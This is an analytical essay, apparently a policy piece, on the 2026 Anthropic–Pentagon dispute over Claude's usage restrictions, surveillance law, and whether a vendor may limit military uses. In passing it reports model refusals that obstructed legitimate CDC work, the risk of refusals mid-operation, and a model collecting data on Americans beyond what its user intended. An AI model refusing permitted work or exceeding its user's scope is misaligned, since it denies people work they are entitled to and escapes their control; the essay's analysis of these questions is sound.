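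Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of FISA's Title VII, but collection has continued because the surveillance court approved another year of it in March. The existing orders run out on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* The ordinary FISA powers to wiretap a particular person with a court order do not expire, as Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) notes. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that in early December Congress was still arguing about whether to renew the section through the annual defense bill and whether to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages.

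The Department can buy data whether or not Congress renews Section 702. But the program shows that the law can regulate what an agency does with data it already holds. Since 2024, the law has required sign-off, written justifications and records when analysts search the collected messages for an American. No comparable statute covers searches of purchased data. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the surveillance court objected in March to search filters that let analysts avoid the Section 702 requirements. The ruling is still secret, and the Justice Department reportedly appealed.

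### The executive order, the manual and the limits on policing

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, covers much of the intelligence work that FISA does not, especially collection abroad. It lets agencies collect publicly available information and requires them to follow procedures approved by the Attorney General when handling information about US persons.

The Department's version of those procedures is DoD Manual 5240.01, from 2016, which applies to its intelligence components. The manual allows them to intentionally collect publicly available information about US persons if they reasonably believe the information is necessary for a function of the Department. The Department interprets "publicly available" to include anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase", so location data that anyone can buy qualifies, even if it is expensive.

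The ACLU and CDT doubt that even this modest test applies to many purchases. An agency that buys a worldwide dataset to study foreigners may not think it is intentionally collecting information about the Americans in it. A 2024 policy for all intelligence agencies calls for limiting sensitive data as far as feasible, but only to the extent consistent with their missions.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the military to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. Developments Today's *The Unanswered Question* notes disagreement over how far the act limits intelligence gathering. Another statute lets the military give civilian police the information it collects in the normal course of its operations.

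### From purchased records to named profiles

An example makes the gap in these rules easier to see. Suppose a defense intelligence office buys six months of location records, with no names attached, for a million phones in one metropolitan area.

The Stored Communications Act does not apply to the office's purchase of the data because the seller is a broker. On the Department's reading, FISA does not apply either. The Fourth Amendment might apply after *Chatrie*, but the office does not need a judge's approval before buying the data. If the office is intentionally collecting information about US persons, the manual applies, and the office must reasonably believe that it needs the data.

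The Pentagon's purchases of commercial data are well documented. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying US phone location data for two and a half years. Special Operations Command bought a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Military customers also bought data that came from a Muslim prayer app and dating apps.

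The office then asks a model to identify the phones' owners. If a phone is at one address most nights and another most weekdays, property records and employer websites can usually identify its owner. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, found that four points of time and place were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a dataset of 1.5 million. No statute requires a warrant for this inference. The manual's rules on US persons apply more clearly once the records identify people, but they do not require a court's approval.

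Next the office adds browsing and financial records. Five parts of the Department, including the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, have bought access to "netflow" data, which records traffic between computers and can reveal what someone reads online. There is less public evidence that the Department buys financial data. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts federal access to customer records held by banks, but it generally doesn't restrict buying spending data from a broker.

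The model now combines the files into a profile of each person, which might include their workplace, church, debts, illnesses and companions. The law offers the least protection at this step. The statutes apply separately to each source of data, and none of them addresses what the records reveal in combination. *Carpenter* comes closest to addressing it, because the Court worried about how easily the government could compile a detailed account of someone's life. But the case concerned one type of record, and the government disputes how far the Court's reasoning extends.

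The model lets the office build profiles on a much larger scale. If an analyst needs four hours to build one profile, a million profiles would take 2,000 analysts working for a year. If a model needs two minutes per profile and the office runs 1,000 copies of it, the same job takes about 33 hours. These figures are invented, but the contrast would hold even if they changed a lot. If the model also attached the wrong name to 2 percent of the phones, 20,000 people would have somebody else's movements in their files.

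Finally, an analyst asks which of the million people attended a particular protest and are behind on their mortgages. The First Amendment protects the protesters from retaliation. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits the records agencies may keep of how people exercise First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorized law enforcement. The Posse Comitatus Act would probably matter only if soldiers went on to enforce the law themselves, not if the office gave the names to the FBI.

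### Anthropic's two claims

Anthropic claims that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. In his public statement, Amodei argued that AI can assemble individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of any American's life (Fortune, 2026). His January essay warned that a government might generate a list of everyone who disagrees with it.

Anthropic is mostly right about the statutes, which Congress wrote when the difficulty of reading so much data helped protect people. But legislators have long foreseen the problem. In 2002, the Pentagon's research agency began Total Information Awareness, a program to find terrorists by searching huge collections of transaction records. Congress cut off its funding the next year after a public outcry, but did not pass a general rule on buying and combining such records. The Department can reasonably argue that Congress knew how to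 stop this kind of work when it wanted to.

Amodei has also asked Congress to close the data-broker loophole, in policy proposals he published in June, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026). His request makes the surveillance restriction look more like a stopgap than a permanent claim to set the rules.

The company's second claim, also in the record before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, was that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. For example, an analyst might ask a model with access to several databases to map a foreign official's contacts. The model could trace those contacts to an American professor, then to her students, and save what it found about all of them.

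Rules that depend on intention would be poorly suited to this case. The manual limits what intelligence staff intentionally collect, and the analyst did not intend to collect anything about the students. The Department might then keep the information on the grounds that it was collected by accident, although a careful office would notice the pattern and correct it.

Anthropic has published much less support for this claim than for the first. The problem it describes is also easier to fix, since engineers could restrict the model's access to databases or filter out US persons, and testers could measure how often it strayed. A more obedient model would not address Anthropic's first concern, because it would build the million profiles as its user intended.

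### The phrase about bulk data

The negotiations seem to have broken down over purchased data. In a memo to staff that leaked in early March, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The Decoder, drawing on The Information's report of the memo, quotes him as saying this was the one line that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic feared most.

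Amodei's account is the only source for the offer to accept everything else in exchange for that deletion, and for the explanation that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or praised him. He wrote the memo to his own employees during the dispute, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he apologized for it on 5 March. His apology for criticizing the administration does not retract his description of the contract, but it is a reason for some caution about the whole memo.

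Other reporting supports his account of what the two sides disagreed about. Anonymous sources briefed on the talks told the New York Times that Michael wanted Anthropic to allow bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Department would not use its models on such data. Some of these sources may have been on Anthropic's side. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, also wrote that the Pentagon refused a ban, but described it as a ban on bulk *collection*.

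Whether a ban covers collection or analysis makes a large practical difference. Anthropic does not sell location records, and the Department can buy them without Claude. A ban on collection would leave the Department free to run a model over the databases it already has. Banning analysis would cover that use, which is the part of the work that needs a model.

According to the same Times report, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA. The ACLU and CDT, which side with Anthropic, say this raises important questions about where the company drew its line, since such material can include many Americans' messages. One possible explanation is that a court supervises FISA collection, while no comparable body supervises purchases. If that was Anthropic's reasoning, its restriction was narrower than the term "mass surveillance" suggests.

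### The Department's replies

The Department's denial of interest deserves some weight. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law, according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). In its 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency also said it kept US location data in a separate database and had approved searches of it only five times in two and a half years. An agency tracking the population would search more often. But the limit was the agency's own policy, and the memo predates models that could make frequent searches worthwhile.

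Michael said no further restriction was necessary because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Some outside experts partly agree. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, argued in Verdict that mass surveillance may already violate the Fourth Amendment, but he thought Anthropic still had sound reasons to want an explicit ban in the contract.

The government's claim that bulk purchases are legal, which Fortune (2026) noted in March, weakens Michael's answer. The laws against surveillance do not stop such purchases unless they count as surveillance, and if they do count and are already illegal, a contract term forbidding them would have restricted the Department very little. The Department did accept explicit wording about purchased data from OpenAI a few days later, though with qualifications.

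The Department has a better argument, which is that the term "mass surveillance" is vague. A military agency can legitimately look for spies and protect its bases, and both tasks sometimes involve Americans. In an article reposted by cybertechmag (2026), Loren Voss, a former military intelligence officer at the Pentagon, said that collecting information on Americans has to serve "a very specific subset of missions", such as a counterintelligence mission that needs information about an American working for a foreign country. She conceded that targeted work can expand into collecting more data. An officer who is unsure whether "mass surveillance" covers a lawful task may delay it or have to ask a company's lawyers about a secret investigation.

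### Hard cases for a ban

Suppose an Air Force base uses a model to screen every public post that mentions the base, perhaps 200,000 a month, for threats of violence. Nearly all the people posting are Americans not suspected of anything, so the screening is clearly "mass." If the model flags the threats and discards everything else, it does roughly what a guard does when reading the base's mail, and a ban that stopped it would be too broad. The comparison no longer holds if the model keeps a file on each person and records who criticizes the base.

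The Pentagon has wrongly kept records of peaceful political activity before. In 2003 it set up a database called TALON for reports of possible threats to military facilities. NBC News revealed in December 2005 that the database included reports on peaceful antiwar meetings, one of them at a Quaker meeting house in Florida. The Pentagon closed it in 2007. TALON collected these reports even though it began with a lawful purpose that almost everyone would support, which is a good reason to write limits on what a screening system may keep.

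A sensible ban on mass surveillance would allow both targeted counterintelligence investigations and routine checks on people with security clearances. Investigating one engineer suspected of selling secrets is not mass surveillance, no matter how many of the engineer's records a model reads. The routine checks cover millions of people, but those people agreed to them when they applied for clearance.

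A search for an unknown spy is much harder to judge. An analyst might ask which phones near a submarine base have also been to a certain foreign embassy. The question is reasonable, and answering it might catch somebody dangerous, but the model would have to search the movements of everyone who lives or works near the base, including people who went to the embassy for a visa. "Mass surveillance" may or may not cover a single search of this kind. Anthropic's phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data" almost certainly would, so the more precise wording would also have blocked a useful investigation.

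After *Chatrie*, police who wanted the same information from Google would need a warrant. A contract could similarly ban such searches of Americans' data unless a judge approved them. Anthropic was reportedly willing to work with FISA material, so it might have agreed to this. But no statute appears to let the Department ask a court to approve searches of data it has already bought, so Congress would probably have to create that procedure first.

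## The argument that military use is for the government to decide

Somebody has to settle borderline cases like the search for an unknown spy, and the Department's main complaint is that a software vendor should not be the one to do it. The complaint doesn't depend on where Anthropic drew its lines. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operational decisions belong to officials who answer to voters and courts.
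2. A usage restriction is an operational decision that a vendor makes in advance.
3. A restriction, or a refusal by the model, may take effect in the middle of an operation and cost lives.
4. The Department should therefore not depend on a system that carries one.

When Hegseth cut Anthropic off, he wrote that the President and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Department also said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in April that operational control belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

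Supporters of the government's position cite the danger to troops just as often. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported Parnell's statement that the "all lawful purposes" standard would keep Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations and potentially putting our warfighters at risk". The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. O’Neill (2026), its chief legal affairs officer, wrote in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure". Thayer added that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or condition access creates a risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

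### Whether civilian control covers suppliers

Almost nobody in the dispute denies that officials should make operational decisions, but the parties disagree about what follows from that. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that making these decisions is the military's role and not a company's. He had said much the same a week earlier in Anthropic's public statement.

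The Constitution makes the President commander in chief of the armed forces, but this does not put him in command of the companies that supply them. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from interrupting weapons production. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that the title did not make Truman "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". Congress has given presidents powers over industry, but those powers come from statutes.

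Michael blurred this distinction in March, when Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. According to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*, he wrote that her ruling sought to upend the President's role as commander in chief. The ruling did not require the Department to use Claude.

The Department's principle sounds like civilian control of the military, but the main theories of civilian control concern a government's relationship with its armed forces, not with its vendors. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington asked how a country can have armed forces strong enough to defend it without those forces taking it over. He favored giving officers wide independence in military matters in return for staying out of politics.

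Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats elected civilians as employers who cannot watch everything their officers do. Officers may "work" as the civilians want or "shirk", and civilians decide how closely to monitor officers and whether to punish them. Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong, so a general may advise against a lawful order but must carry it out if the civilians insist.

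The civilians' right to be wrong gives them the last word over their officers, but it does not oblige a software company to help them. A company commands no troops and can't overthrow the government. An officer swears an oath and can go to prison for disobedience, whereas a company owes the government what it promised in a contract. In Feaver's terms, a contractor might be shirking if it broke its promises, but it is only bargaining if it asks for different terms before it signs.

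The theories do extend to some companies. In *The Market for Force* (2005), Deborah Avant examined who controls violence when a state hires firms to provide security and military services. A model that plans operations does work that staff officers used to do, so its maker has more influence over decisions than the maker of a rifle. If Anthropic trains Claude to prefer some courses of action to others, those preferences could affect the plans a commander sees. That is a reasonable concern about democratic control, but Hegseth's clause is about the vendor's written terms rather than how the model behaves.

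### Veto or description of the product

A veto is a power to say no when a decision comes up. Anthropic's restrictions ruled out two kinds of use before anyone proposed a particular operation, and the Department had accepted them for more than a year, as Anthropic (2026) stressed in its April brief to the D.C. Circuit. On this view, the restrictions are part of the description of Anthropic's product. Similarly, a company that sells trucks unable to ford rivers has not vetoed a river crossing, because an army that needs to cross can buy a different truck.

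The comparison with a truck that cannot cross a river is flawed because Claude may well be able to do what Anthropic forbids. The Department can test a physical limit and plan around it, but Anthropic could lift a usage restriction at any time. Officers may understandably resent losing a capability that is on their own computers. Anthropic's claim about reliability falls somewhere between a physical limit and a usage restriction, since it concerns performance, which the Department would rather test for itself.

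The State Department official Jeremy Lewin gave a better reason for calling a restriction a veto. He wrote, in a post reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic and the DoW*, that a private company's terms of use "can change and are subject to interpretation". If Anthropic can rewrite its policy during a contract, decide what counts as "mass" surveillance and grant exceptions case by case, it has a continuing role in the Department's decisions. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an official similarly complained that both restrictions had a considerable gray area and that negotiating individual uses was unworkable.

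Whether a restriction leaves wartime decisions to the vendor depends on how the parties write it. They could fix the wording for the whole contract term, list the exceptions and send disagreements to somebody other than the vendor. The Department would still give up uses it might want, but no Anthropic executive would have to make a decision about them during a war.

CDR Salamander (2026), in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, compares Anthropic's terms with the "national caveats" that he had to plan around at the headquarters of the NATO-led force in Kabul. CDR Salamander is the pen name of a military blogger. Governments sent troops to Afghanistan on condition that they not do certain things, and some contingents could not leave their bases. His irritation is easy to understand, because such conditions complicate every plan and leave the dangerous work to others. Yet a country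 that kept its soldiers on base did not gain a veto over the war. Commanders knew the caveats in advance, and the alliance took the troops anyway. (The countries could also say that they were answering to their own voters, which Anthropic can't.)

### The contract terms Michael inherited

By Michael's account, the Department's contracts with Anthropic once contained many more than two restrictions. He took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, read the agreements and found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", he told Pirate Wires (2026). The terms barred using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with physical force, such as missiles and bombs). The Daily Wire quotes him as saying the Department could not use the model to move a satellite either. In an August 2026 podcast interview transcribed by CDR Salamander, he also listed battlefield management and defense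 against a missile attack among the barred uses.

If Michael described these terms accurately, they were badly unsuited to a military customer. He joked that the contract should have been with GEICO, an insurance company. He asked for permission for all lawful uses because he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people would need. He had good reason to want something simpler than 25 pages.

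The terms are not public, and parts of his account are hard to reconcile with other facts. He blames Biden administration officials, who were in office when Claude first reached classified networks in 2024. But Trump was already president when the Department began using Claude Gov and signed its own agreement with Anthropic. Amodei's statement of 26 February listed "operational planning" among the Department's existing uses of Claude. The phrase could mean planning supplies rather than strikes, but its inclusion suggests that the terms were looser in practice than they sound in his account.

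The 25 pages explain well why the Department wanted a new contract, but they do little to explain why it refused the one on offer, since only two restrictions were still in dispute by February. Michael told Pirate Wires that these two issues were "red herrings" that Anthropic had leaked to the press because they sounded frightening. It is odd to end a relationship over unimportant issues, but he may have meant only that they misrepresented what the talks were mostly about.

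### The missile-attack hypothetical

Michael's best-known example is a missile attack on the United States that Claude could help defend against. He and other officials have described the conversation several times, and the details vary.

| Account | Scenario | Answer attributed to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | Hypersonic missiles, discussed in early December | Check with the company during the attack |
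| The Philadelphia Inquirer | One intercontinental ballistic missile, discussed in January | Call us and we would work it out |
| Pirate Wires | A hypersonic barrage, with 90 seconds to act | Perhaps an exception, but call every time |
| SecurityWeek | A Chinese hypersonic missile | "OK, we'll give you an exception for that" |
| Michael's sworn declaration | A meeting on 4 December | Call in real time for an exception to a red line |
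| CDR Salamander | A Chinese hypersonic missile, with two minutes to act | Call us |

Anthropic called the claim that Amodei told officials to ask permission "patently false" and said every draft contract it proposed had allowed missile defense. Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

Both sides may be remembering real events. Somebody at Anthropic might have said "call us" when Michael first raised the case, and the company might later have written an exception into its drafts. In SecurityWeek's version, also in Michael's own words, Anthropic simply grants the exception, which fits the company's denial fairly well. Albergotti also reported that Amodei told Hegseth on 24 February that the Department could use Claude to automate missile defense. The draft contracts would be better evidence than anyone's memory.

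The scenario is artificial because militaries track missiles with specialized software, and a general language model would be a slow and strange choice for the job. Even if Claude were involved, no officer would spend the last 90 seconds calling Anthropic. The company had no way to stop the model, so the crew would use it, and any dispute over the contract would come afterwards.

The practical harm would come much earlier, when engineers were designing the missile defense system. If the contract did not clearly allow the use, they would probably leave Claude out, and the defense might be worse as a result. A vague ban on autonomous weapons could have this effect even though Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael told Pirate Wires about the Golden Dome, a planned missile shield partly in space, which would have to distinguish warheads from decoys faster than people could.

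A written exception for missile defense would solve that problem. Michael says exceptions don't work because he cannot predict the military's needs for the next 20 years. Nobody can, but few AI contracts last that long. The $200 million agreement was for two years, and the parties could have added exceptions at renewal.

### The question about the Venezuela raid

In early January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude was reportedly used in the operation through Palantir. Afterwards someone at Anthropic reportedly asked someone at Palantir about Claude's role, and a Palantir executive told the Pentagon about the question. Michael has called this the real "trigger point" in the talks.

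The official who spoke to Axios said that an Anthropic executive had asked whether the military used Claude, and that the way the executive asked implied disapproval because people had been shot. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic wanted to know specifically how the military had used Claude, and so was "trying to get classified information". He also said the company was implying it might withdraw the software or add a guardrail to stop a future operation.

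Anthropic's spokesperson denied to Axios that the company had discussed the use of Claude in specific operations with the Department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". The spokesperson added that the two restrictions had nothing to do with current operations.

The evidence for a threat is thin. Michael heard about the conversation secondhand, and even he describes the threat as something Anthropic implied. The Palantir executive, who could say more, remains anonymous. In a memo of 2 March, quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael also complains that Anthropic's leaders questioned a use of Claude that its terms "clearly permitted". He does not name the operation, but he almost certainly meant this one. If the use was clearly permitted, Anthropic had no contractual ground to object to it, and the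 inherited terms did not prevent Claude's use in a raid that involved kinetic strikes.

Palantir's alarm is still understandable, and asking more politely would not solve the underlying problem. A vendor that cannot see how a customer uses its model must either ask whether the customer is keeping its promises or rely entirely on the customer's honesty. But questions about a secret raid can easily look like an attempt to supervise the military, and the Department can reasonably object to a contract that gives a company a reason to ask them. An independent inspector with a security clearance could check compliance instead.

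### Refusals in the middle of an operation

The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 are the Department's only example of a model declining to work. The government's lawyers cited them repeatedly, although they involved the commercial version of Claude. An email from Anthropic in the court record described the issue as "almost resolved", so the fix took some time. The record contains no evidence that the agency thought Anthropic had acted maliciously or carelessly, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

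The episode does show that safeguards meant for the public can obstruct legitimate official work, and that a vendor may find out only after someone complains. A unit under fire can't wait for a fix the way a health agency usually can. But the episode is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had tailored to national security work.

Claude Gov could still refuse a request, however. Fortune reported in February that Anthropic had built its two restrictions into its models as well as its contracts. The Department's tests should catch refusals of common requests, but they may miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances, which often arise in war.

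An "any lawful use" clause does not change the model, so it would not have prevented the refusals at the health agency. The government's lawyers also told the court that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a model's behavior before delivering it, whatever the Department's contractual rights, and the clause cannot remove that danger either. A company that intended to do that would have no reason to insist openly on restrictions. Testing and a second supplier would address both problems far better than changing the contract.

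### The comparison with an aircraft maker

Michael says he told Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." He added that the Department decides that for itself when it buys from Boeing or Lockheed. Most people would agree, since it would be absurd for an air force to have to consult Boeing before crossing a border, and Boeing has never asked for anything like that.

Foreign buyers of American aircraft do accept limits like this from the US government. The Arms Export Control Act allows sales for purposes such as legitimate self-defense, and a buyer needs American consent to pass the aircraft to another country. A country can therefore command its own air force and still accept a seller's conditions because it wants the aircraft. This shows that a real sale can carry conditions on use, though not that a company should impose them, since these conditions come from an elected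 government. Such conditions also give buyers a reason to look elsewhere, and France has long built its own fighters partly to avoid needing anyone else's permission.

The Department could make better use of the comparison with aircraft. An aircraft's maker normally sets limits on speed and load, and the military can exceed them if its own engineers accept the risk. By the same reasoning, Anthropic should warn the Department that Claude is unreliable in autonomous weapons and let the Department decide whether to use it. This is a strong answer to the claim about reliability, but it does not address Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance.

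The uses of a language model are harder to predict than those of an aircraft, which supports both sides' arguments. Boeing knows what a bomber is for when it sells one, but Anthropic's model can summarize a budget or help choose targets, and new uses keep appearing after the sale. A seller therefore has more reason to state which uses it did not intend, and a buyer has more difficulty listing in advance everything it will need.

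Aircraft also stay in service for decades, while a model may be out of date within months, so the Department has to keep going back to the vendor. Every new version gives the vendor a chance to change the terms or the model's behavior. Aircraft are also becoming more dependent on vendor updates. The Department stopped accepting new F-35 fighters for about a year from July 2023 because Lockheed Martin's latest software and hardware upgrade was not ready.

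An aircraft also has no trained views about its mission. Anthropic publishes a document describing the values it wants Claude to have, which it calls a constitution. Michael ridiculed the name by asking "What about our Constitution?" His underlying point is sensible, because a commander may want to know whose values a planning tool will follow if they conflict with a lawful order.

The difference is smaller once the Department has installed Claude Gov, because Anthropic can then no longer access it, much as a manufacturer can no longer access an aircraft it has sold. Lewin's warning about a system that a company "can switch off at any moment" would apply better to a model running in the vendor's own cloud.

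### Starlink near Crimea

The war in Ukraine supports the Department's position much better than any of its own examples. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones used Starlink, lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore harmlessly, according to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023).

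Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction.

The corrected version supports the Department's argument nearly as well. The limit existed before the operation, but the Ukrainians apparently did not know where it applied. While the operation was under way, they had to ask Musk, a private executive, to lift it, and he decided based on his own judgment of the risk of escalation. Neither Ukrainian nor American voters had given him that authority. His fear of a nuclear response was not foolish, but a government with access to intelligence was better placed to judge the risk.

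He has also said that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from providing service in Crimea without the US government's approval. If so, the episode is a weaker example of private power, because the government also had a say.

In July 2025, Reuters published a more damaging report about SpaceX. It said Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to Reuters, soldiers lost communications and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is true, a supplier cut off service during a military operation, which is what Michael says he feared Anthropic would do.

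Starlink is a hard case for the view that a supplier's limits only describe its product, but it differs from Anthropic's case. SpaceX runs the satellites and can change their coverage at will, while Anthropic had no such access to Claude Gov. The Ukrainians also had no settled agreement on where the service would work, whereas Anthropic's two restrictions were in writing. Neither restriction would have allowed Anthropic to cut off service in one region because it disliked an offensive there.

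The Pentagon responded by signing its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023, rather than by excluding SpaceX. Isaacson reported that SpaceX agreed to sell equipment and services to the US military and give up control of their coverage. The Pentagon reduced the risk by buying control of the system, and it already had most of that control over Claude Gov.

### Depending on one supplier

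The Venezuela episode alarmed Michael partly because the Department had no replacement for Claude, which until recently had been the only AI model authorized for classified work. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) quotes his worry about the next operation: "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened". He took the question to Hegseth, and the Pentagon's leaders realized how much they depended on one company.

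Any single supplier would have been a problem, even one with no usage restrictions, because software also fails for ordinary reasons. Michael's remedy was to bring in several companies. "I need redundancy," he said. If one model fails on 1 in 100 urgent requests and a second fails just as often for unrelated reasons, both will fail on only 1 in 10,000. (The figures are invented, and similar training could make two models refuse the same request, so the real improvement would be smaller.)

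Having more than one vendor also makes any one vendor's restrictions less dangerous. If another model is available for autonomous weapons, Claude can keep sorting intelligence reports without its restrictions endangering anybody. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September, Michael said 90 percent of the Department's classified AI work had left Anthropic. The Department was then far less exposed to a refusal by Claude than in January.

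Michael also wanted to give every company "the same exact terms". Probably the best practical argument for a uniform clause is that a second supplier can't be used for a forbidden purpose if it has copied the first one's restrictions. If the Department had accepted Anthropic's terms, employees at the other companies might well have pressed for the same ones. This argument holds even if Anthropic's restrictions would rarely have affected an operation.

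Many of Anthropic's defenders accept that the Department may refuse to depend on a restricted system. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called Lewin's principle "entirely defensible" and said the way to enforce it was to decline to do business with companies that reject it. A brief published by the Society for the Rule of Law cites both Anthropic's right to configure its products and the Department's right to refuse them. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it and the Department should not work together if they cannot agree on how to do so.

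O'Neill goes further, arguing that a company that sells into the defense industry and markets itself as indispensable cannot then claim a right to decide when the country may use its technology. She treats the Department's reason for finding another supplier as a reason Anthropic must drop its conditions. Her argument would be most persuasive if the country had no adequate substitute. An official told Axios in February that the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government work, but the Department has since moved most of that work to them.

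## The argument that a developer may refuse

Anthropic's defenders give four reasons why a developer may refuse some military uses, often without separating them: any seller may turn down a sale, a developer knows best where its product fails, it shares responsibility for uses it could foresee, and it may protect democratic values where the law has fallen behind. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) includes all four in little more than a page.

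These reasons justify different amounts of control. A company might decline a contract, sell its model but rule out one use, or keep some control over how the model is used after delivery. Declining a contract leaves the Department free to buy elsewhere, while keeping control after delivery comes closest to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

### A seller's freedom to decline

Unless a law requires it, nobody has to sell to the government on terms they dislike, and the government doesn't have to buy. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, states that the company has never challenged the Department's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms.

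A seller may also offer less than the customer wants. Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, so the Department was asking for something the company does not sell. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) adds that Congress has told agencies for over thirty years to buy commercial technology where they can, and that this technology is traditionally sold on the seller's commercial terms.

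This argument is the least controversial of the four grounds, largely because it establishes so little. It protects a company that refuses for a silly reason as much as one that refuses for a good one. It gives the Department no reason to think the two restrictions are wise, and it gives Anthropic no say after delivery beyond the terms the customer signed.

O'Neill's complaint about companies that market themselves as indispensable is an objection to this argument. Dependence does create obligations. A lawyer may turn down a client for almost any reason, but usually needs the judge's permission to withdraw during a trial. By the same reasoning, Anthropic owed the Department an orderly exit, but not a promise to stay on whatever terms the Department set. Amodei offered such an exit, with Claude available on Anthropic's proposed terms "for as long as required". The two restrictions would still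 have applied in the meantime, but Amodei wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the restrictions had not slowed the military's adoption of its models.

### The maker's knowledge of its product

Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so the company may know about failures that a customer cannot easily find. If some of those failures could kill people, Anthropic has a reason to keep the model away from work it cannot yet do.

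A claim of this kind justifies restricting a use only as long as the evidence supports the claim. It also justifies a small continuing role for the developer, because a maker that discovers a defect after delivery should tell the customer, but it does not justify giving the developer the power to stop an operation.

American law already takes account of what military suppliers know, mostly by encouraging them to warn the government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from certain lawsuits over defective designs. To qualify, a contractor must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. If AI companies followed that approach, Anthropic would give the Department its test results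 and the Department would decide.

Amodei went beyond a warning and wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". A company can knowingly sell a dangerous product to an informed customer, as explosives makers do. To justify refusing, Anthropic therefore also needs the premise that it would share the blame for any resulting harm.

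### Responsibility for foreseeable uses

Most people accept that someone who knowingly supplies the means for a serious wrong shares some responsibility for it. The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee a use that a customer has asked it to permit, even though it cannot foresee everything its customers will do.

This ground justifies declining a contract and restricting a use, but it also seems to justify more than Anthropic asked for. A company that feels responsible for what its customers do would want to know what they are doing and have some way to stop it. Yet Anthropic told the court that it had never used its policy to control customers.

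Critics respond that a developer's refusal changes little if its rivals will sell to the Pentagon. Hegseth made a similar point to Amodei on 24 February. By then OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to loosen their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Scientific American.

The philosopher Bernard Williams considered almost the same problem in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who can get a job in a laboratory working on chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the work, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a keener chemist who will advance the research faster. On a simple count of consequences, George should take the job. Williams thought this left out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

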